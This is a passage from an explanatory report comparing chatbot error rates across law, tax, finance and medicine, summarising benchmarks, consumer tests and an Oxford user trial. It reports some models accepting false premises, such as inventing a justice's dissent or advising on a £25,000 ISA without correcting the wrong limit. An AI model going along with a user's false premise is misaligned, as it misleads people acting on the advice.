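The field rates probably also mix two different tasks. The hallucination rate was 74.1% for requests for recent papers and 55.0% for requests for classic papers, both well above the overall rate of 42%. This is probably because the overall figure includes another part of the audit, in which models picked papers from a supplied list and had little opportunity to invent any. When models had to rely on memory, the rates in all four fields were probably higher than published.

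Error rates varied more between models than between fields. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of 56.8%, about five times the 11.4% of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, while the worst field had about twice the rate of the best. All ten models were small or mid-tier, so these rates are a poor guide to how leading models perform today.

HalluHard allows a cleaner comparison within a single field, because it scores coding questions in four programming languages the same way. Nearly every model failed least often in Python, by far the most widely used of the four. GPT-5 failed on 28.7% of its answers in Python, 47.3% in R, 62.0% in Elixir and 63.3% in Scala. Failure rates for Opus 4.5, a stronger model, varied much less, from 20.0% in Python to 30.0% in R. This suggests that better models need fewer examples to learn a subject. If so, the gaps between well-documented and poorly documented fields should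 shrink over time.

### How obscure the fact is

Even a field that people have written a lot about can contain obscure facts. Medicine has an enormous literature, but a question about one recommendation in a national guideline may depend on a single document.

HalluHard includes a separate experiment that compares chatbots' answers about little-known subjects with their answers about invented ones. It used 350 short questions on art, geography, history, research and science. In art and research, half of the questions were about real but little-known works, such as paintings by minor artists in local galleries or papers with fewer than 50 citations. The other half were about invented works. Both halves used the same templates, asking for example who made a work or when, so they differed only in whether the work existed.

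The field made little difference, but whether the work was real mattered. Contrary to what one might expect, models were more likely to answer "I don't know" about invented works and more likely to give a wrong answer about real, obscure ones. The designers suggest that an invented title is absent from the training text, so the model has no information to draw on and declines to answer, while a real but obscure title appears just often enough to prompt a guess.

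This is good evidence that the subject label alone doesn't explain much, but the five fields didn't include law or medicine. The experiment also had no questions about famous works, so it doesn't directly show that obscure facts are harder than well-known ones.

In an earlier experiment, which Naser summarises, Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o for references on mental health conditions. The model invented 6% of the references for major depression, but 28% to 29% for less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. This difference, for one model within one field, is nearly as large as the one between AI research and structural engineering in Naser's audit.

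Obscurity could also explain why Opus 4.5, without search, did so much worse on medical guidelines than on legal cases. Textbooks, lecture notes and later judgments discuss leading cases, and each mention repeats roughly what the court decided. A guideline's exact wording may appear in full only in the guideline itself. HalluHard makes a similar point about research papers, whose titles appear all over the internet while their detailed findings appear mostly in the papers. Nobody has tested this explanation on the medical questions, but it fits the large improvement with search, which gives the model the guideline itself.

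### Statutes, precedents and the Japanese bar exam

Law is the clearest example of a field containing two kinds of fact with very different error rates. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) tested three models on 21 essay questions from the exam that future Japanese judges, prosecutors and lawyers must pass. The models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, are all old by now. Each answered every question under three prompts, producing 189 essays.

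A law graduate checked every mention of a statute or an earlier court decision in the essays. A mention counted as wrong if the name or number didn't match a real statute or decision, or if the model misquoted the source. Of 2,575 mentions of statutes, 381 were wrong (14.8%). Of 441 mentions of court decisions, 295 were wrong (66.9%).

The test favoured statutes because one of the three prompts supplied the text of the relevant ones, but this can't explain the whole gap. Even if all the errors on statutes occurred under the other two prompts, the error rate there would be about 25%, still far below the rate for precedents.

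Repetition is again the more likely reason. Japan's Civil Code has a fixed set of numbered articles, and everyone who writes about contract law cites the same ones. There are far more court decisions, and most attract little comment. A decision's date and case number also can't be worked out from anything else, so a model that hasn't memorized them can get them right only by chance.

Choi and colleagues also found large differences between legal subjects. In administrative law, 14.8% of all mentions were wrong, compared with about 25% in civil and commercial law and 41.4% in criminal procedure. They don't report how many mentions in each subject were precedents. If essays on criminal procedure rely more on case law, the subject would have a high error rate even if models knew its statutes and precedents as well as those of other subjects.

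The model o3 produced 539 of the 676 errors, so the results describe it more than the other two models. It also made about 1,800 citations, compared with roughly 400 from GPT-4o. Yet the experts gave o3's essays higher marks, around 30 out of 100 compared with 17 for GPT-4o. A checker can find few citation errors in an essay that cites little, and a bad answer can have a low hallucination rate. The average mark across all the essays was 25.6, just above the 25 needed to avoid an automatic fail.

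### Change over time and differences between places

Tax rates change every year and building regulations every few years, while the structure of the heart stays the same. A model that answers only from its training data should therefore make more errors in fields that change quickly.

The best evidence here is the difference between recent and classic papers in Naser's audit. All ten models hallucinated more often when asked for recent work, by between 12 and 24 percentage points. But "recent" meant 2020 to 2025, and much of that work was already available when the models were trained. The result may have less to do with outdated knowledge than with obscurity, since people have had less time to write about newer papers.

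None of these tests measures the more dangerous mistake of giving an outdated rule. The bar exam study removed this problem by telling the models to apply the law in force on the date of the exam. Someone who asks a chatbot about this year's tax allowance gives no such instruction. If the chatbot gives last year's figure, it will look correct to anyone who checks it against an old web page, unlike an invented court case.

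Location can cause errors in two ways. Smaller countries produce less text, so facts about them are more obscure. Naser cites an earlier study by Mugaanyi and colleagues in which more than 80% of references were hallucinated when the prompt mentioned lower-income countries. Users also may not say where they live, so a tenant in Scotland who asks about notice periods may get an answer that is correct for England. This matters less in medicine, because the same infection generally responds to the same drugs in every country, though national guidelines and drug names differ.

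Asking a model the same tenancy question for each of twenty countries would be an easy way to test how much its accuracy depends on the country. HalluHard and the bar exam study don't do this. Comparing their results wouldn't show the effect either, because the two studies used different models, questions and definitions of an error.

### Who chose the questions

Researchers made the questions in HalluHard deliberately hard and decided what counts as hard in each field. A set drawn from real conversations avoids this problem. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) uses 400 conversations from a collection of one million that people had with chatbots between April and August 2023. Annotators read all 800 answers and found hallucinations in 31.4% of them. The rate was highest for mathematics and number problems, at 60.0%.

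The definition of hallucination is also broad here. Of the 251 answers with hallucinations, 157 conflicted with the facts and 85 with what the user had asked, for instance by answering a different question. The annotators agreed with each other only moderately. Ren and colleagues also left out most conversations about stories and code because they are hard to mark objectively, so even this set doesn't fully reflect what people ask.

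Some of the mistakes, which now seem dated, were errors of reasoning. One model answered that an object falling from 100 metres doesn't hit the ground with the same energy that another object gains when lifted to that height. Another failed to solve a simple puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball. Both problems could be solved using only the information in the question and a little school physics or algebra.

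Science questions can test either memory or reasoning. Naser's audit shows how badly smaller models do at remembering which paper first reported a result. Models have improved enormously since 2023 at questions that require reasoning, such as working out how much energy a falling object has. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists mathematical and scientific reasoning among the gains over the previous version, Opus 4.8. A 2023 ranking of fields by accuracy would have put mathematics last, and it would be badly wrong for current models.

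Professional questions often require both recall and reasoning. To work out the tax on the sale of a house, a model has to remember the current rates and reliefs and then do the arithmetic. Better reasoning fixes mistakes in the arithmetic but not a rate that the model remembers wrongly.

Questions within one profession can involve very different tasks. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) gives average hallucination scores for eight medical specialties, where lower is better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.060 in neurology and 0.142 in radiology. Radiology was the worst specialty for all six models with published scores, probably because its cases depend more on reading images. It also supplied 679 of the roughly 1,100 cases. If each specialty had supplied the same number of cases, every model would have had a better overall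 score for medicine.

### How to read a ranking of fields

The choice of questions can produce a large gap between fields even when a model is equally good at both. Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of common questions wrong and 60% of rare ones, in law and in medicine alike. Its error rate on a question set is then:

(share of common questions × 5%) + (share of rare questions × 60%)

Error rates can differ between fields solely because the test writers chose different mixes of common and rare questions. For example, a chatbot might get 5% of common questions and 60% of rare ones wrong in both law and medicine. If 80% of the legal questions are common, its error rate in law is 16%. If only 20% of the medical questions are common, its error rate in medicine is 49%, about three times as high.

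All 15 of the HalluHard setups without search had lower error rates in law and coding than in research and medicine, so the order is not a quirk of one model. But all 15 answered the same questions, and they would show the same agreement if the medical questions in the set were simply harder.

HalluHard's results are much more useful for comparisons within a field, where every model answers the same questions and has the same judge. Without search, GPT-5.2-thinking had a lower error rate than Opus 4.5 on legal cases, 33.5% against 44.8%. Comparing the same model with and without search is also fair, and it shows that search helps far more with medical guidelines than with case law, which is probably the most practical finding in the table.

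Comparing fields fairly would take a different kind of test. Researchers could match the questions for obscurity, for example by choosing facts that appear about equally often in public text, and count errors in the same unit in every field. That would show whether law is harder than medicine for a language model. Or they could sample questions in proportion to how often people ask them in each field. This would not separate the causes of the differences, but it would give a much better estimate of the risk to users. It would still need a separate measure of how serious the errors are, because the most serious errors can occur in a field that has few of them.

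## Tests of legal, tax and financial answers

Before 2024, the evidence on chatbots' legal mistakes was largely anecdotal. In the best-known case, a Manhattan lawyer filed a brief in 2023 citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. To measure how common such mistakes were, Stanford University researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's PaLM 2 more than 200,000 questions each about American case law, according to their own summary, Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024). The questions ranged from who had written a court's opinion to whether two decisions were in tension with each other.

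In that first account, the models hallucinated on 69% to 88% of the questions. They hallucinated at least 75% of the time when asked about a court's core ruling, and most did no better than random guessing when asked how one decision related to another as precedent. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the same group, gives the overall range as 58% to 82%.

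The models also made more mistakes about lower courts than about the Supreme Court. Among the federal appeals courts, they did best on the influential Second and Ninth Circuits and worst on those in the middle of the country. As in other fields, models seem to be most accurate on the subjects people write about most. This is unfortunate for ordinary litigants, whose cases mostly start and end in lower courts.

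These rates are a poor guide to current assistants, because all three models are long obsolete and had to answer from memory. A more lasting contribution is the idea of "contra-factual bias", the tendency to accept a false premise in a question. If a user asks why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the case that established a right to same-sex marriage, a model may invent her reasons, although she joined the majority. Lawyers rarely make that mistake about a famous case, but people who misunderstand their own legal position often ask questions with false premises.

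### Legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate American legal research, responded to the problem with chatbots that first retrieve documents from the company's own database and then write an answer from them. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues tested the claim with 202 questions of four types:

- 80 general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation
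- 70 questions whose answer depends on the place or the date, such as whether employers in the Sixth Circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult
- 22 questions with a false premise, such as a request for a case holding that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from someone's solar panels
- 30 questions of simple recall, such as who wrote a particular opinion

The researchers registered the questions publicly before running them, so they could not pick the ones that made the products look bad. In spring 2024 they tested three legal products and, for comparison, GPT-4 without search. They told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may well have raised its error rate.

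Legal experts marked every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained anything false, or if it was true but cited a source that didn't support it, which the study calls "misgrounded". For example, an answer correctly stating that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage is accurate if it cites *Obergefell*, but misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, the 1966 case behind the warnings that police give to suspects. Refusals and answers with no citation counted as incomplete.

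This definition makes sense for lawyers, who have to cite authority in court. But for a tenant who only wants to know whether she has to move out, a true answer that cites the wrong case may do no harm. The study's hallucination rates therefore don't measure the share of answers that would have misled her.

LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate, 18% incomplete and 17% hallucinated. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, a Thomson Reuters product, was accurate on 42% of questions and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated on about one question in six but gave incomplete answers to 62%. Roughly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination, so its overall rate was low mostly because it completed so few answers. GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three.

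Answer length explains part of the difference. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI, and a single false statement was enough to fail an answer. The marking was also somewhat uncertain. Another expert who independently marked 48 of the answers agreed with the original verdict 85% of the time.

Many of the errors involved real documents. Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States*. Lexis+ AI presented a Missouri law against sleeping on state land as in force, citing the decision in which the state's supreme court struck it down. The link led to a real case about the right law, so a user would have had to read the case to discover the error.

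Software can catch invented cases more easily than this sort of misreading. *Benchmarking Legal Hallucination Detection* tested several automated checkers on excerpts from legal briefs with planted errors. The best one reliably detected cases that didn't exist, but struggled with misquotations and misrepresentations of real cases. A test that only checks whether citations are real will miss much of the kind of error Magesh and colleagues found.

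### ChatGPT and lawyers on the same questions

*VLAIR* (2025), a study by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, gave the same questions to AI products and practising lawyers, so it helps show whether a lawyer would have done better, which the results above do not. Large American law firms contributed 200 research questions with model answers. In July 2025, Vals AI put the questions to ChatGPT, with web search, and to three specialised legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). A US law firm supplied the lawyers, who had two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI.

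Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and presentation 10%. The four AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80% and the legal products scored 78% to 81%. A Business Wire press release about Alexi's results gives the lawyers' accuracy as 71%.

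The title of LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) is a fair summary of the average scores. Each answer could earn up to three points for accuracy, and only a missing or substantively wrong answer earned zero. An answer that reached the right conclusion but had errors serious enough to cast doubt on the whole still earned one point, so an accuracy score of 80% does not mean that 80% of the answers were right.

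Averages like these can hide how often an adviser is badly wrong. An adviser who earned full marks on 80 questions out of 100 and zero on the other 20 would average 80%, while one who earned two points out of three on every question would average 67%. Yet the first would give 20 useless or dangerous answers and the second none. The real differences were much smaller than in this example, but Vals AI found that the lawyers had fewer zeros than the AI products and often lost marks because their short answers left out details in the reference answer. Someone about to act on the advice might reasonably prefer the lawyers.

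One question asked about remedies in California when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers recognized from the vocabulary that it was about selling securities, and scored 100%. Some of the AI products treated it as a real estate question, and their scores ranged from 3% to 80%. On a question about whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofits, the lawyers gave a thin answer and scored 18%, while every AI product scored at least 80%.

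Some of Vals AI's other figures are hard to reconcile with its overall scores, which are safer to use. It reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of questions, by an average of 31 points, and that where the lawyers won, their average margin was 9 points. That would put the AI products about 21 points ahead overall, but their overall scores were only 5 to 9 points higher. The margins may compare the lawyers with the best AI answer to each question.

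The result also has limits. The lawyers could not ask follow-up questions, which is much of what a client pays for. The questions came with a note on which jurisdiction's law to search, which an ordinary user may not know to specify. Vendors could also withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. This may make legal products as a group look better than they are, but it doesn't affect the comparison between ChatGPT and the lawyers.

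The specialised products were no more accurate than ChatGPT on average, which is probably the most interesting result for a member of the public. They did cite better sources, scoring six points higher on that measure, but this matters more to a lawyer than to a client.

### Whole pieces of legal work

By 2026, tests had moved from questions to whole assignments. Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark that May. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes its 1,250 tasks, which cover 24 areas of practice. In each task, the model receives a short instruction, like one from a partner to a junior lawyer, and a folder of documents, some of them irrelevant. It must then produce a finished document.

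In one task, the model reviews the contracts of a fictional software company that a buyer wants to acquire for $458 million. It must find every clause that a change of ownership would trigger and write a memo for the board. To pass, it must meet all 57 pass-or-fail criteria, which cover nine legal issues hidden in the files. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report that finds eight out of ten risks is not 80% useful, because a missing risk could change the terms of the deal.

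Artificial Analysis runs its own version of Harvey LAB on 120 private tasks. In July, *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first, with 14.2% of tasks passed, while 13 of the 28 models passed none. The current version, *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, adds a check for hallucinations, defined as errors found by comparing the finished work with the documents in the folder. A hallucination is "material" if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point, and a single material hallucination reduces the score for the whole task to zero. Minor errors don't affect the score.

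| Model (highest effort setting) | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Muse Spark 1.3, from Meta, meets more of the criteria than any other model in the table but also makes by far the most material hallucinations. It would have ranked first under a marking scheme that only lists what a good answer must contain. The two OpenAI models at the top of the table make about one material hallucination in every 17 to 33 tasks, a low rate for documents this complicated.

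Vals AI also runs the benchmark, but without a hallucination check. In its November results, *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon leads with 27.1% of tasks passed and 96.3% of criteria met. GPT-6.2 Astra passes 16.3% of tasks, close to its score from Artificial Analysis. Wonder Full passes 23.3%, about ten points above its Artificial Analysis score. The hallucination check is a likely reason, since it would lower Wonder Full's score far more than GPT-6.2 Astra's. But the two companies use different judges and software, and Vals AI warns against comparing their results.

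Argon can meet 96% of the criteria but pass only 27% of the tasks because passing a task requires meeting all of its criteria. The full benchmark has more than 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task. If a model had an independent 96.3% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all 60 only about 10% of the time (0.963 to the power of 60). Argon's pass rate is higher than that because its failures cluster in some of the tasks.

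A task can fail over a missed deadline or a formatting choice, so the pass rate doesn't mean that the best assistants get three quarters of legal questions wrong. The assignments are also much harder than a question about an eviction notice. Both leaderboards rank only AI models, so they don't show how often a junior lawyer would meet every criterion. The hallucination count seems more relevant to ordinary users than the pass rate, because it separates errors that would mislead a reader from those that wouldn't, which few of the other tests do.

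### Everyday questions

*ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*, by the British consumer organisation Which?, uses questions much closer to those the public asks. In September 2025, Which? asked six AI tools 40 common questions about money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. Its experts, including staff from its money and legal helplines, rated the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which includes whether the tool gave adequate warnings.

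Perplexity, an AI search engine, came first with 71%. Google's AI Overviews scored 70%, Gemini 69%, Microsoft's Copilot 68%, ChatGPT 64% and Meta AI 55%. Like the scores in the Vals report, these are averages of marks. An answer could lose marks for omitting a warning even if all its facts were correct.

The legal errors were mostly half-truths. When asked about slow broadband, AI Overviews and Meta AI said that customers could leave their contract without a penalty. This is true only if the provider has signed up to a voluntary code, and not all have. When asked about a builder's bad work, Gemini advised withholding payment. Which? advises against this because the customer might then be in breach of contract. *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin's longer account of the same test, adds that the tools often overlooked differences in the law between parts of the UK and surprisingly rarely suggested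 consulting a professional on legal and financial questions.

In 2026, Which? ran a second test, putting 15 personal finance questions to the free versions of five tools. Gemini scored highest for accuracy, at 67%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity scored lowest, at 58%. The tools did well on simple questions whose answers are easy to find online, such as how to pay off debt and how much the state pension is worth. They did worse on information that changes. ChatGPT recommended a savings product that didn't exist and referred people with lost pensions to a service that has closed. Copilot and AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024.

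The tools were fairly good at asking for missing information, at least when the gap was obvious. When researchers asked how much they could borrow for a mortgage, ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked for details including the user's salary and deposit, while the two Google tools asked only for the salary.

The tools often didn't ask which country the user was in. Asked about travel insurance for people with existing medical conditions, ChatGPT and Gemini answered that insurers look back over the past 60 to 180 days, which is American practice. British insurers generally want to know about conditions from at least the past two to five years. A British traveller who followed the American rule could leave out a condition she should have declared and have a claim refused.

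Google rightly objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample. Perplexity came first of six in the first test and joint last of five in the second, and neither ranking is strong evidence of how reliable it is. OpenAI replied that it got different results when it ran the questions with search enabled. This may well be true, but users of the free version don't necessarily turn search on. Both tests are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes assistants make than of how often they make them.

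Problems with local law extend beyond everyday questions. In the Vals AI report, participants scored 14 points lower on average when a question involved more than one jurisdiction, but only 14 questions did, and ChatGPT's score didn't drop. The law firm Allens had senior lawyers mark AI answers on Australian law, and the average marks for citations ranged from 1.19 out of 3 for Gemini 1.5 to 1.60 for OpenAI's o1. Those models are old, and without the same questions on American or English law, we can't tell how much of the weakness was specific to Australia.

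### What a wrong allowance would cost

The most widely quoted error from the first Which? test concerned ISAs, British savings and investment accounts with tax-free returns. People can pay in up to £20,000 a year. The researchers asked "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?", deliberately getting the limit wrong. ChatGPT and Copilot gave advice on investing £25,000 without correcting the limit. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it, even though Meta AI came last in the test overall. Meta AI and Perplexity also suggested what to do with the other £5,000.

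Someone who followed ChatGPT's advice would risk breaking the rules of HMRC, the UK tax authority, by paying £5,000 too much into an ISA. The cost would probably be small. If the extra £5,000 earned 4% interest and lost its tax exemption, the saver would have £200 a year of taxable interest and owe at most £40 on it at a 20% tax rate, or £80 at 40%. Correcting the mistake with HMRC would also take time. If the saver used only one ISA provider, it would probably refuse the excess payment, so the saver might find out before any harm was done.

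An outdated capital gains tax rate could cost a user more. In October 2024 the UK raised the higher rate on most gains from 20% to 24%. A person with a taxable gain of £50,000 who relied on the old rate would set aside £10,000 for a bill of £12,000. She would have owed the £12,000 anyway, so the error costs her less than £2,000, unless she can't pay on time or wouldn't have sold had she known the new rate. The builder example could be even worse, since a customer who wrongly withholds payment could weaken her position in a dispute over the whole job.

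These errors affect an accuracy score about equally. To estimate the harm, testers would have to work out how much each wrong answer would cost and how many users would act on it. Checking whether a figure is right is much easier, which is probably why most tests do only that.

### Tax returns and tax research

Tax is convenient to test because a return has a correct answer. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) gave models all the information for 51 fairly simple American tax returns and asked them to calculate the results. In July 2025, the best model got fewer than a third of the returns right.

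*TaxLab*, a newer benchmark from Columbia University's DAPLab research group, is considerably more realistic. It has 55 fictional taxpayers for the 2025 tax year. The researchers wrote 3,142 tax rules as a computer program that produces the correct return for each case. An accountant checked the rules, cases and returns. The model receives a blank return, guidance from the US tax authority and some of the taxpayer's details. It has to get the rest from a simulated taxpayer, who answers only the specific question asked.

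TaxLab therefore tests whether a model asks for the facts it is missing. Claude Opus 5.5 got every important field right in 64.0% of cases, the best result of the nine models. Claude Fable 5.1 reached the right final outcome most often, in 81.8% of cases. The cases cover 63 tax issues in total and are probably more complicated than most people's returns.

Models have improved a great deal since 2025, but the two benchmarks can't show by how much. TaxLab's models could consult official guidance, and removing it lowered GPT-6 Astra's share of perfect returns by 7.3 percentage points. The models also had tools for filling in and checking the return, so a person who just types a tax question into a chatbot may get worse results.

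The best models' remaining errors are concentrated in a few places. For example, Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental expenses was 5.2 times its average. This is fairly good news, because users or regulators could check known weak points more carefully, which isn't possible when errors are random.

For professional tax research, Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) uses 193 private questions, mostly about American corporate tax. Tax experts wrote a list of checks for each question and marked about 40% of them as essential. Failing one essential check reduces the score for the question to zero. Otherwise the formula is:

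task score = rubric score × (0.7 + 0.3 × citation quality)

The rubric score is the weighted share of checks that the answer passes, and citation quality is the share of cited sources that are real and authoritative. An answer that earns 90% of the rubric points and has half its citations meet that standard would score 0.9 × 0.85, or 76.5%. The formula doesn't measure whether a source supports the claim attached to it. A true statement that cites a real and authoritative but irrelevant source would lose nothing on citation quality, although Magesh and colleagues would count it as a hallucination.

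Claude Fable 5.1 led in September with 77.6%, but it passed every check on only 49.2% of the questions. Models did best on calculations (top score 88.0%) and worst on disputes and precedents (71.1%). The top score for looking up the right rule was 81.3%, so the best models seem to have less trouble finding a rule than deciding which of several rules and rulings applies.

The essential checks have a large effect on these scores. One public question is whether partners in New York and California get a refund when a certain tax credit exceeds their state income tax. Twelve of the 18 models scored zero, and eleven of those twelve failed the same essential check, on how New York treats a partner who receives the credit from more than one business. A model could correctly explain the refund rules, the main subject of the question, and still score zero for leaving this out. A tax department might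 want this strictness, but it makes the result a poor measure of how often the main answer is wrong.

### Chatbots and a tax helpline

People with a tax question might ring the tax authority. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) found that only 18% of callers reached an agent within 15 minutes in the 2024–25 financial year. According to the Office's announcement of the report, auditors also rang the agency with general questions, and staff accurately answered only 17% of those about individual tax and about 54% of those about business tax or benefits.

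Unpublished's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025) reports that in the auditors' tests, the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, Charlie, answered two out of six questions accurately, while other publicly available AI tools answered five out of six.

Six questions are too few to establish an error rate. If an assistant gets five out of six right, its true accuracy on questions like these could plausibly be from about 36% to more than 99%. Even the bottom of that range is about twice the staff's score on individual tax, though the comparison is fair only if the two sets of questions were about equally hard.

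A Canadian who phones the tax agency with a simple question instead of asking ChatGPT may wait a long time and get a wrong answer. But the agency's staff were much more accurate on questions about a caller's own account, which they can look up and a general-purpose assistant normally can't.

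## Tests of medical answers, and what happens when people use them

Researchers have rated chatbots' medical answers in much the same ways as their legal and tax answers. In medicine, they have also given ordinary people a chatbot and scored the decisions those people made with it. A chatbot whose answers are rated excellent can still be useless to people making these decisions.

### Expert ratings of set questions

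A study in BMJ Open found that half of chatbots' answers to medical questions were problematic, one of the most widely reported figures of 2026. According to BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026), the researchers asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 questions in February 2025, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts rated the 250 answers, and HealthDay (2026) reports that they found 30% "somewhat" and 19.6% "highly" problematic.

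An answer counted as problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment or to harm, even if the answer contained no false statement. The raters also marked answers on completeness and looked for false balance, which means presenting scientific and unscientific claims as if they had equal support.

The researchers wrote questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, on subjects where misinformation is already common. They acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. The 50% failure rate applies to these loaded questions, and the rate for ordinary health questions could be much lower.

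Of the 49 highly problematic answers, 40 were replies to open-ended questions, which usually asked for a list, rather than closed questions, which had a defined answer. A test made up only of short factual questions would therefore have missed most of the worst advice. The chatbots almost never refused to answer. Meta AI refused two questions, on anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments, and the other four chatbots refused none.

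One figure in BMJ's summary looks wrong. The summary reports that 29 of Grok's 50 answers were highly problematic, which would leave only 20 such answers for the other four chatbots combined, but it also reports that quality did not differ significantly among the five. The 29 may well be Grok's total for both kinds of problematic answer.

The study's summary names the chatbots but not the model versions, and the study appeared in April 2026, 14 months after the test. It is therefore weak evidence of how often current assistants give bad medical advice. Its finding about open-ended questions is more likely to remain true.

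### Marking against physicians' criteria

OpenAI's HealthBench uses a checklist for each conversation instead of an overall rating. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations developed with 262 physicians from 60 countries. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the conversations cover 26 specialties and 49 languages and have 48,000 marking criteria, about ten per conversation.

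Suppose, for example, that a user writes that her father has chest pain and is sweating. One criterion might be that the reply tells her to call an ambulance immediately, and another that it explains what to do while she waits. A grader decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The original grader was a language model, GPT-4.1, and OpenAI found that it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

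Checklists make marking more consistent, and they can reward behaviour that a short-answer test ignores, such as asking for missing information. But, as in the legal tests, an average can hide a dangerous omission. If the ten criteria counted equally, a reply that met every criterion except mentioning the ambulance would score 90%. Giving that criterion more weight reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Vals AI's tax test addresses it by making some checks essential.

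*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that the best models' average scores on HealthBench doubled within a year, but that their worst-case performance was a third lower than their average. They remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for context.

The most recent scores come from a newer version, HealthBench Professional, which tests the sort of help that clinicians want. Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* gives the results at its launch in April 2026:

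| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 60.5, according to LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results. The site warns that this score, which OpenAI's method adjusts for length, is not comparable with the HealthBench scores Anthropic publishes for its own models.

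The physicians' low score is striking because they had unlimited time and internet access. The choice of conversations should also have favoured them, because about a third came from physicians trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and the test heavily overrepresented the hardest ones. However, OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it. A busy doctor may also write a short reply that is adequate for a colleague but misses half the points on a checklist. The 11-point gap between two versions of GPT-5.4 suggests that the product built around a model can matter as much as the choice of model.

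NOHARM, a test led by researchers at Stanford, Harvard's hospitals and the University of California, San Francisco, tries to measure directly how much harm the failures would do, which average and checklist scores don't show. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) report in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* that the test covers 100 clinical cases and that 29 physicians developed its marking standard. The share of responses with the potential for severe harm ranged from 8.9% for GPT-5.5 to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick, an older model from Meta.

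These figures apply to 100 selected cases, and most health questions are probably less risky than those. Klaus and MacCarthy, who are calling for safer systems, therefore go too far in treating the figures as the rate at which chatbots give dangerous advice. The figures also measure potential harm, which becomes actual harm only if somebody follows the advice and nobody catches the mistake. Still, one response in eleven is a high rate for the best model in the range, and it's more useful than an average mark.

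### The Oxford trial

In all these tests, the model receives a question that somebody else has prepared. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when users have to prepare the question themselves. Their randomised trial, published in Nature Medicine, had 1,298 participants in the UK and was the largest user study of its kind.

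Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain. In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends, and in another a new mother is constantly exhausted and out of breath. Each participant read a scenario and had to decide what they would do if it were happening to them at home, and say what they thought the medical problem was.

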